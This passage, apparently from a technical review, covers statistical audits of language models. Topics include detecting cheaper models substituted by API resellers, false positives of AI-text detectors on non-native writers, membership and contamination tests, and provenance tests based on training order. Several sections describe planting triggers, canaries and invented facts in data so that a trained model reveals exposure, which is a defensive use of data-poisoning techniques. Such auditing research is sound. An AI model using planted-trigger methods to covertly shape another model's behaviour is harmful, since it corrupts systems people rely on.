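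Tian's alternative, called LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official API. At each turn, the auditor collects four official replies and finds the rank u of the reseller's reply among them, with a low u meaning that it looks less like the claimed model. With four references and a 5% cut-off, one turn can expose at most a quarter of substitutes, so the test combines several turns using Fisher's method:

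F = −2 × Σ log u

For four turns, the cut-off is 15.5. Ranks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.08 give 18.1, which is above it, so the test would flag the reseller even though no single rank would be striking alone.

On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP flagged 81% of the sessions in which a cheaper model replaced the original after the fourth turn, and 5.6% of honest sessions. The 16 official replies for Sonnet cost about $0.45. The auditor has to collect them at about the same time as the reseller's replies, because official services change too.

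Other tests for resellers look for facts or habits that distinguish one model from another. *KBF* (2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, checks which obscure facts a model can recall. It reports catching all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 commercial endpoints and rejecting none of 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, which asks for random numbers and compares the model's preferences. IRIS also estimates what share of requests the reseller sends elsewhere.

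### What audits of real resellers found

The largest published audit of resellers used no likelihood scores. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the official APIs are unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in total.

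The main method was LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. The string test compared the resellers' answers with official ones on four benchmarks and found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

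Zhang and colleagues checked both methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them honest. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. The string test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If all 24 endpoints were honest, a 3% error rate would produce fewer than one failure on average, so 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong at several of them.

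The evidence about which models were answering is weaker. Only four of the 11 mismatches pointed to another company's model, such as GPT-4o-mini matching Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. Two pointed to a larger, more expensive model from the same family as the advertised one, which a dishonest reseller would have no reason to serve. At two services, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but both services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, far too high for a model of that size. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so it may have detected a real difference but named the wrong model.

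A service can also pass an identity check and still perform worse than the official API. All three services passed the LLMmap check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but accuracy on MedQA, the medical benchmark, was about 37% through each of them and 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Six of the 24 endpoints advertised DeepSeek models, whose weights are public, so an auditor with enough hardware could repeat the tests on those six using likelihood scores.

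## Why do these tests go wrong when nobody is cheating?

A score shows how probable a text is under a model, and many things besides cheating affect that probability. Honest students, developers and API providers can therefore fail these tests. Such factors can also hide real evidence, so a developer who did train on a disputed text can pass.

### Human writing that is easy to predict

The best-known false accusations involve people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They used 91 essays written for the TOEFL English exam, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than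 the rest. The average flag rate fell to 11.8% for the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and rose to 56.7% for the American essays after it simplified theirs. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

Later work confirms the result for those English essays but shows that it doesn't hold in every language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) rescored the essays with a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, and found an average surprisal per token of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. In Czech the order was reversed, with 3.48 for learners and 3.19 for native schoolchildren. Learners' smaller vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, but their grammar mistakes make it less so. The mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has more complex word forms than English. Al Ali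 and colleagues also tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against the learners.

Grammar may also explain why one detector flagged more manuscripts after professional editing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared manuscripts by non-native writers before and after native speakers edited them. Among those from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. The editors had probably removed mistakes that made the text harder to predict. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 16.7% of the originals but only 7.6% of the edited versions. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse than others.

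One remedy is to build or calibrate the detector on the kind of writing it will judge. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues did this for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. The remedy worked less well in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which used three-quarters of a collection of English essays by German and Spanish speakers to set up its detectors. On the remaining essays, Binoculars was right 68% of the time, Fast-DetectGPT 72%, and the paper's own detector, DivEye, 82%.

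Formulaic prose causes similar errors. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors are especially prone to false positives on literature reviews. The Czech study shows how much a separate cut-off for each genre can help:

| Texts | Average surprisal, human | Average surprisal, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly news, with some books | 3.30 | 2.14 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 1.67 |
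| Thesis abstracts from 2020–21 | 2.34 | not tested |

A cut-off halfway between the two figures in the first row would be 2.72. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Al Ali and colleagues measured, that cut-off would flag about 86% of the human Wikipedia articles and 85% of the thesis abstracts. A cut-off halfway between the two Wikipedia figures would flag about 11% of the human articles and still catch 97% of GPT-4o's. That is a large improvement, but an 11% false-positive rate is still far too high to justify accusing anyone.

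Detectors can flag one group of writers more often than another for reasons other than predictability. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a classifier trained to recognise GPT-2's text on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, so low perplexity can't explain the gap.

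Famous passages are an extreme case, because a model may have memorised them. Suppose a speech appears so often in the training data that a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. The surprisal of each token is 0.010 and the entropy is 0.056. If both models in Binoculars assign these probabilities, the ratio is 0.18, far below the cut-off of about 0.80 that Cui and colleagues used. Over 100 tokens, the Fast-DetectGPT score is about +1.0, whereas the human writer in the earlier three-candidate example averaged −4.5. Both detectors correct for expected surprisal, but the speech's actual surprisal is even lower than that. Searching for the passage solves the problem when it is famous, but is less reliable for text that is common in training data and hard to find online, such as old product manuals.

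### A stand-in unlike the generator

A detector can also fail because the scoring model differs from the model that wrote the text. The original *DetectGPT* paper (2023) tested all nine pairings of three generators with three scoring models and found that detection was worse when the two differed. This mismatch usually causes the detector to miss machine-written text, because the text looks human if the scoring model assigns a low probability to the generator's typical phrasing.

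*DALD* (2024) offers one remedy, which is to fine-tune the stand-in on a small collection of the generator's texts to bring its probabilities closer to the generator's. A teacher using this method would have to guess which chatbot a student used or prepare a stand-in for each one.

In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2025) accept the mismatch and try to cancel its effect. Their detector, SurpMark, sorts the surprisals of a text's tokens into a few levels and counts how often the text moves from one level to another. It compares these counts with those from a human collection and a machine collection, both scored under the same stand-in. Any error in the stand-in's scores for a generator's text should also appear in its scores for similar texts in the machine collection. SurpMark matched or outperformed other detectors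 on several generators, but this reasoning holds only if the collections resemble the text being tested. In their benchmark, Baidya and colleagues found no detector that worked well on new generators and new subjects at the same time.

### A reference model that trained on the disputed text

In a membership test, the wrong reference model can erase a real signal. Suppose the target M and the reference R would both give an article a log-likelihood of b if neither had trained on it. Training on the article raises this by g_M for the target and by g_R for the reference. The logarithm of the ratio is then

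log P_M(x) − log P_R(x) = (b + g_M) − (b + g_R) = g_M − g_R

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured a typical gain of about 0.022 per token from training on a document once, late in training. For an article of 500 tokens, g_M would be 11. With a clean reference, the auditor sees all 11. If the reference also trained on the article and gained as much, the auditor sees 0. If the reference gained 0.03 per token, perhaps because it trained on the article twice, the auditor sees −4, which looks like evidence that the target did not train on the article.

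In the extreme case, the target model serves as its own reference. When Ilić and colleagues tried this with their attack on fine-tuned models, the AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.500, which is chance. Using a reference they had fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text lowered the AUROC by only 0.031, so extra training does little harm if it doesn't include the disputed texts. For pre-training, it is hard to find a reference that hasn't been trained on the disputed texts because, as Duan and colleagues describe, developers' web collections overlap.

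An auditor with enough computing power can train a clean reference. To measure how much this helps, Banaei and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The institute had already released a run with the same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions, so the researchers had an almost perfect reference.

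On new documents that the model had seen once, this reference gave an AUROC of 0.767. Another run, which the institute trained with the data in a different order, kept 92% of the advantage over chance, so an auditor who can retrain the model loses little of that advantage. An auditor can avoid retraining by using the published version of the model from before this stage of training, but it is a much weaker reference. Detecting training on a whole collection with 80% power would take 87 matched pairs with this version, compared with 13 for the near-perfect reference.

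Even with the near-perfect reference, the test identified only 3.8% of individual members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Using a separate cut-off for each kind of document raised this to 16.5%. A clean reference recovers the signal, but a single reading of it varies so much between documents that the test still can't distinguish most members from non-members.

A poor baseline can also produce a false signal. In the same experiment, arXiv papers that the model had not trained on gained 0.042 per token over the reference run, more than the 0.023 that the inserted papers gained over their partners. The model had trained on other arXiv papers and probably got better at predicting the whole genre. A publisher who compared the two models on its own unused papers would see a clear rise and might accuse the developer. Subtracting the rise on similar papers that were certainly not used removes this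 error, but few publishers have such papers.

### When web text is no longer mostly human

Some detectors use a model trained on web text to estimate how probable a text is among human writers. This estimate gets worse as more of the web is machine-written. Suppose a share w of the training text comes from the generator M and the rest from people. A perfect model of that mixture would give text x the probability (1 − w) × P_Q(x) + w × P_M(x), and the detector's ratio would become

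P_M(x) / ((1 − w) × P_Q(x) + w × P_M(x))

This ratio can never exceed 1/w. If w is 20%, a text that is 1,000 times as probable under M as among human writers gets a ratio of 4.98, and one that is 10 times as probable gets 3.57. The order of the texts stays the same, so in theory a new cut-off would repair the detector. In practice, ordinary errors in the model's probabilities could easily be larger than the remaining differences between the ratios.

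This is a deduction from the formula, not a measured effect. It would fit Binoculars' failure with the recent Gemma pair in the test by Cui and colleagues. But that result is weak evidence, because the Gemma pair differs from the older Falcon-7B pair in many other ways.

Evidence that people's own writing has changed is mixed. Al Ali and colleagues found no significant change in the average surprisal of thesis abstracts from a Czech university, which was 2.34 in 2020–21 and 2.33 in 2023–25. This doesn't show how many students used a chatbot, because the abstracts were already about as predictable as some machine text. Park and colleagues did find a change. Professional editing raised the Fast-DetectGPT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.038 for manuscripts submitted before 2023 and by 0.013 for later ones. This may be because more of the later authors had already polished their manuscripts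 with a chatbot, leaving less for the editors to change.

A detector's task is also less clear when a model has polished a human text, because whether that text should count as machine-written depends on what the school or journal allows. In the Chinese benchmark of Yang and colleagues, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.874 when a model continued a human opening, but only 0.626 when the model lightly reworded a human text.

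An auditor can avoid part of the problem by keeping a reference model from before 2023 and setting the cut-off on human texts from the same period. But such a model assigns low probability to recent names and events, whoever writes about them, so the cut-off will slowly become outdated. To update it, the auditor needs new texts that were certainly written by people, for example under supervision. These may not be representative, since Schnell points out that schoolchildren in an exam, novelists and scientists do not share a single distribution of writing.

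### Numerical and formatting noise

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the server's hardware, its software and how many other requests it is processing. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the program picks, and the rest of the response may then differ.

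In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always took the most probable token. An identity test that required an exact match would therefore often reject a genuine model.

The choice of serving software can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on a standard reference program and five other widely used ones, with the same weights, prompts, hardware and requested settings. In the worst case, a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K maths problems on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama. A customer who saw that gap might well suspect that the provider had substituted a cheaper model.

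The main causes were hidden defaults. Ollama penalised repeated words and added an extra marker to the start of the prompt. Turning off the penalty raised accuracy by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. A second study, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), found no significant differences between one program and its baseline in 33 comparisons with deterministic settings, but found 19 when each program used its own defaults. Formatting can cause the same kind of false alarm, as the missing space did in the string test on Mistral-7B.

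Matching the defaults removes the largest differences but not the rounding effects. Pape and colleagues found that turning off a single speed optimisation could still change accuracy by 3.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. No optimisation consistently raised or lowered accuracy, so an auditor can't correct for these changes with a fixed adjustment.

Small numerical errors affect scoring a finished text less than generating one, because an error at one token can't change the tokens that follow. In most of the configurations that Pape and colleagues tested, the log-probability of the top candidate typically differed from the reference program's by less than 0.01. This hardly matters for detection, where human and machine text in the Czech news collection differed by more than 1 per token. It could matter for membership tests, where the average effect in OLMo 2 was 0.022.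 Averaging over 500 tokens would shrink random errors of 0.01 to about 0.0004, but an error always in the same direction would stay at 0.01, almost half the effect. The auditor should therefore score the target and the reference with the same software and hardware, which is impossible if the target is available only through an API.

For identity tests, Karvonen and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off on a pool of honest configurations, much as API-TAIL does. They also have the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The auditor can then predict more than 98% of the provider's tokens. With this method, 300 tokens were enough to recognise 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. But a wide pool can hide small changes. With one Qwen3 model, honest servers with two types of GPU differed enough that a change in temperature from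 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect.

### Cut-offs and base rates

Even a detector without any of these faults will flag some human-written texts. The proportion of its flags that are wrong depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written, using a detector with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 45 of the machine-written essays and 47 or 48 of the 950 human-written ones, so more than half of the accused students are innocent.

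The same result follows from the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The test is 18 times as likely to flag a machine-written essay as a human-written one (90% against 5%). Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 19, or a probability of about 49%.

The table shows how this changes for 1,000 essays if power stays at 90%:

| Machine-written essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
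|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 50 | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A stricter cut-off greatly reduces false accusations, but it also catches fewer machine texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Binoculars caught 41% of the machine texts in the test by Cui and colleagues. The school would then catch about 21 of the 50 machine essays and accuse about one innocent student.

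The school also can't treat the percentage a detector displays as the probability of cheating. Schnell explains that a result such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score, or an estimate for a group of texts with a different base rate.

The false-positive rate is uncertain when the cut-off is not set to produce a chosen rate. Park and colleagues converted the scores of all 13 detectors to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for each. On the same human manuscripts, the false-positive rate was 99.8% for plain log-likelihood and 0.0% for Binoculars. Much of that difference may come from the choice of 0.5, because a raw score has no natural midpoint.

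The remedy is to set the cut-off using human texts of the same kind, but confirming a very low error rate takes many of them. If a detector flags none of n human texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no false flags.

Running a second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors often make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and found an average false-positive rate of 61.2%. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed in flagging at most three essays on average, but they agreed on 18. Predictable writing may cause every detector to flag the same student. Earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay are more useful, because they don't depend on how predictable the student's writing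 is.

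## Can an audit be sound without trusting the reference model?

Honest audits often go wrong because the auditor guesses wrong about how an innocent case would score. The auditor can avoid guessing if someone made a random choice that could have reached the model only through training. Suppose a newspaper draws a random number between 1 and 1,000 and prints it at the foot of a page. An auditor then scores the page under the target model with each of the 1,000 numbers. If the model never trained on the page, the printed number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest and at most a 1% chance of being in the top ten.

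This is true of any model, however odd its probabilities are. A model may give 777 a high probability, but the newspaper was still unlikely to draw it. Nobody has to estimate how predictable the article is, because all 1,000 versions of the page are identical apart from the number. The rank-based uniformity test for APIs also gets its null distribution from random sampling.

### The order of a benchmark

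*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions as the random choice. It assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order was equally likely to be published. A model that never trained on the file should then not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, whereas one that did may have memorised that order.

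The auditor joins all the questions into one long text, scores it under the target, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles. If four shuffles match or beat it, p is 0.05. Each extra shuffle means scoring the whole benchmark again.

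A second version of the test avoids this limit. It cuts the list into blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and measures how far the log-likelihood of the published order exceeds the average for the shuffled orders. Suppose the excess averages 0.4 over 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is then 2.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. This p-value is approximate, but it can be extremely small when the model has memorised the order.

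To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. For test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, the block version gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. It failed to detect those that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, reliable detection required about four copies. They found little evidence of contamination in well-known open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which they consider borderline given how many tests they ran.

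The guarantee disappears if the published order was not random. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical papers. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found a similar problem in PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. The test gave a p-value of 0.002 for one audited model, but 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older general model that they think could not have trained on medical questions. PathVQA groups questions by slide, and shuffling breaks up the groups.

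Testing a model that hasn't seen the benchmark helps, but it can miss a pattern in the benchmark's order. A second older model, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.0 on PathVQA, so testing it alone would have raised no concern about that benchmark. The same kind of miss could also affect another result in the audit. Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005 on a benchmark called SLAKE, and Xu and colleagues treat this as a real sign of exposure partly because neither older model had a significant result there. But a newer model might simply be better at using some pattern in the order. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before release and to state that they did, which would rule out this explanation.

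The test also misses many kinds of contamination. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, point out that it works only if the developer's software feeds large parts of the file to the model together. If the software separates the questions and mixes them with other data, the model can memorise them all without learning their order. The test would probably miss reinforcement learning on individual questions for the same reason, and it would probably miss paraphrases too.

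### Can an ordinary membership test offer the same guarantee?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an audit can't be sound without trusting the reference model. In their example, a publisher has to convince a judge that a model was trained on one of the publisher's articles. The relevant false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the article if the developer had trained the model without it. LiRA estimates this rate by training models without the article, but an outsider doesn't know what else was in a commercial model's training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model anyway.

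Publishers can measure how often the test flags other texts that the developer certainly did not use, but that rate can differ from how often the test would flag the article if the developer had not used it. In an example from the paper, the article has a loss of 0 in half of the training runs that exclude it and a loss of 1 in the other half, while every other unused text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its measured error rate is zero, but it would flag the article in half of the runs that exclude it.

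Choosing the comparison texts more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date are similar, but comparing them doesn't show whether older articles were in the training data. The developer may also have last visited the publisher's site a year before the cut-off, in which case none of the articles assumed to be in the training data were actually there.

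An audit could also compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually better written, which could affect its score. Publication also changes what other people write, so a model can pick up details of a text without training on it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" in the text than to "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, news and fan sites. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes standard audits because they don't distinguish training on a particular record from training on similar material.

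The argument rules out a guaranteed error rate for an outsider testing an ordinary text. The example with two possible losses shows that an estimated error rate can be badly wrong, but not how often it is. Not every such test is worthless, since a strong result could still justify asking the developer for its records. Unlike an outsider, the developer could also rerun part of the training without the disputed text, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2.

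Some researchers have tried to create better comparison texts instead. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) first shows how hard this is by randomly splitting one author's blog posts into two groups and fine-tuning a model on one of them. LLM Dataset Inference still gave false positives, which the paper attributes to a small difference between the groups. Random assignment should make such differences harmless, but only if the test accounts for how the split was made. If the auditor splits whole posts and then counts every passage as an independent observation, the p-value will be too small. The paper's solution, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, proved unreliable in the tests by Zarzecki and colleagues.

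Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. Two of them, random canaries and watermarks, require the owner to plant something before publication. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage. If the publisher tries 1,000 prompts and each has a billion roughly equally plausible continuations, a model that wasn't trained on the passage has about a one in a million chance of producing the right one. This figure is only a rough guide because nobody can count plausible continuations exactly. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues showed that extraction also has low power.

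### Planting a random choice before publication

A *canary* is a random string that the owner inserts into a text, like the number in the newspaper example. It should mean nothing to readers, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put random strings into several documents, or replaced random letters with lookalike characters. They also tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for strings that were already on the web, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. A canary in a single article would therefore probably go undetected.

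Canaries can also damage the text. Rastogi and colleagues found that lookalike characters lowered one Llama model's score on a trivia benchmark from 68.9% to 44.3%. Owners can hide a string from readers, but a developer's cleaning software may remove it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) looks for canaries that readers won't notice and whose false-positive rate would stand up in court.

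STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues' method, varies the wording instead. A language model rewrites each text several times, each time with a different secret key that determines which words it slightly favours. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the target model consistently has lower perplexity on the published versions than on the private ones, it probably trained on the published versions.

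They tested this by continuing the training of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included rewritten versions of four benchmarks. Although each question appeared only once, the p-values were between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁶. PaCoST, the paraphrase test, detected one of the four. Rewriting every version is important because a simple word-count classifier can usually tell human questions from machine paraphrases, but it could not tell apart versions written with different keys.

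These p-values depend on more than the random draw. In the benchmark experiments, Rastogi and colleagues drew one public version for each whole benchmark. They found that about five private versions were enough, but with five, the draw alone could not give a p-value below 1/6. The smaller p-values also rely on the assumptions that a model that has not seen the rewritten texts has no general preference for one key and that the questions provide independent evidence. Tests on such models produced no false positives, which supports these assumptions. An owner who wanted an exact guarantee could make a separate random draw for each question.

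Rastogi and colleagues think STAMP meets the conditions set by Zhang and colleagues, because all the versions have the same meaning and benefit equally from any public discussion of the text. That answers the Harry Potter objection for ideas, but the exact wording of the published version can still reach the model without the owner's page if other websites quote it.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) also rewrites a benchmark with a secret key, and reports that models score about the same on the new version. *DyePack* (2025) adds questions that contain triggers, and assigns each trigger a randomly chosen answer. A model that trains on the file may learn to give those answers when the triggers appear. With eight triggers and four possible answers to each, a model that had not trained on the file would match all eight by chance once in 65,536 cases.

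The auditor only has to read the model's answers, so this also works through an API that returns no probabilities. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) has the same advantage. In its method, the data owner plants invented facts in ordinary prose and later asks the model about them. If the owner picks a made-up painter's home town at random from a list of 100, a model that wasn't trained on the planted text has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the right town from the list.

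### Random strings that are already there

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct answer for data owners who didn't plan for an audit. Web pages and computer code already contain random-looking strings, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes that a program calculates from a file). Anyone who knows the format can generate more strings that were just as likely to occur.

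The test compares each of 100 strings in a suspect collection with 127 generated alternatives. It combines several membership scores and checks whether the real strings' ranks among the alternatives are spread evenly, as they should be if the model did not train on the collection. With three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, every collection from the training data had a p-value of 0.0031 or less. The p-values for unused collections ranged from 0.066 to 0.96.

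The generated strings must match the format of the real ones exactly. If the real strings use capital letters and the generated ones don't, the test produces false positives. The real strings must also be unique to the owner. The hash of a popular program may appear on thousands of pages, so a model could have learned it without training on the page in dispute.

Rossi and colleagues extend the idea to GSM8K by changing the numbers in its maths problems and recalculating the answers. This is less secure, because the people who wrote the problems did not choose the numbers at random. They may have picked 48 clips because 48 is easy to halve, and a model that was never trained on these problems could give 48 a higher probability for the same reason.

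### The order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a company has secretly built its product from another developer's model. The test relies on the random shuffling of training data, which most developers do anyway. Models retain recent training examples a little better than early ones, so a copy or a fine-tuned version should give slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in the original developer's order. An independent model has no connection to that order, even if it trained on the same texts.

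*Fresh in memory* (2025) provides separate evidence that models retain this kind of information. It reports that after a small Llama model was fine-tuned on several datasets in turn, its activations reflected the order in which it had learned about different entities.

The developer scores a sample of n training texts under the suspect model and calculates Spearman's correlation ρ between the log-likelihoods and the texts' positions in training. For an independent model,

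t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution, which gives the p-value. Suppose the correlation is 0.01. With 10,000 texts, t is 1.0 and p is 0.16. With 100,000 texts, t is 3.2 and p is 0.0008. The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of texts.

They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. The three least detectable Pythia versions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with an average surprisal of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the originals. A Pythia model that researchers often use, supposedly trained on the deduplicated Pile, matched the order of the ordinary Pile with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so it appears to be mislabelled.

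If the suspect API returns only text, the developer can send it the start of each training text and check whether the next token matches. This gives only a crude estimate of the token's probability, but with 3 million texts and one response to each, it gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. For an API that does return probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that an audit would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices.

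### How much text does it take without access to the model?

Sometimes the developer has only the text, such as the posts of a suspected social media bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case. The first finds phrases of up to eight tokens that also occur in the training data and checks whether the matches tend to come from late in training. For text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. The method needs far too much text to examine one account, but it might show whether a whole platform contains a lot of text from the model.

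The second method repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a new order. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001.

A more realistic test used three existing versions of OLMo 2 that had trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. With 640 tokens of text from one version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was 0.0014. This is too low because the normal spread of scores was estimated from only two other versions. The usual correction for so few versions would raise it to about 0.12. A developer would need to retrain more copies to draw a firm conclusion from so little text.

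*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses a different random choice, the initial values of a model's weights. The test requires the weights of both models, so it cannot be used on a model available only through an API.

### What a reference model can still add

A reference model can make these tests more sensitive without becoming a source of false accusations. In the training-order test, the developer can subtract each text's log-likelihood under a reference model before calculating the correlation. This removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts. The table shows p-values for a Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile:

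| Reference model | p-value with 4 million tokens | p-value with 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.0012 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.16 | 0.0079 |

The best reference, Pythia-6.9B, had trained on almost the same texts in a different order. This overlap helps here because it cancels nearly everything except the effect of the order, though it would ruin a membership test. A poor reference such as Pythia-160M reduces the test's power, but the false-positive rate stays the same as long as the reference model's probabilities do not depend on the random choice.

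The same correction could help with canaries. If many models favour 777, subtracting a reference model's score for each number would make it easier to notice that the target favours the printed number. Banaei and colleagues chose at random which document of each pair to train on, so a weaker reference increased the number of pairs their test needed but did not make false accusations more likely. Most of these designs, including theirs, are much better at showing that a developer used a collection than that it used a particular document.

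### What each design costs

| Design | Random choice | Preparation | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Order of the questions | The benchmark's author shuffles them before release | Token probabilities |
| Canary | Inserted string | The owner inserts it before publication and records the draw | Token probabilities |
| Reworded versions | Which version to publish | The owner rewrites the text and keeps the other versions private | Token probabilities |
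| Trigger questions or invented facts | The planted answers | The owner plants them before publication and records the draw | Answers only |
| Natural identifiers | Strings already in the text | None, but the auditor must know the exact format | Token probabilities |
| Training order | Order of the training data | The developer keeps a record of the order | Token probabilities, or text responses to many more queries |

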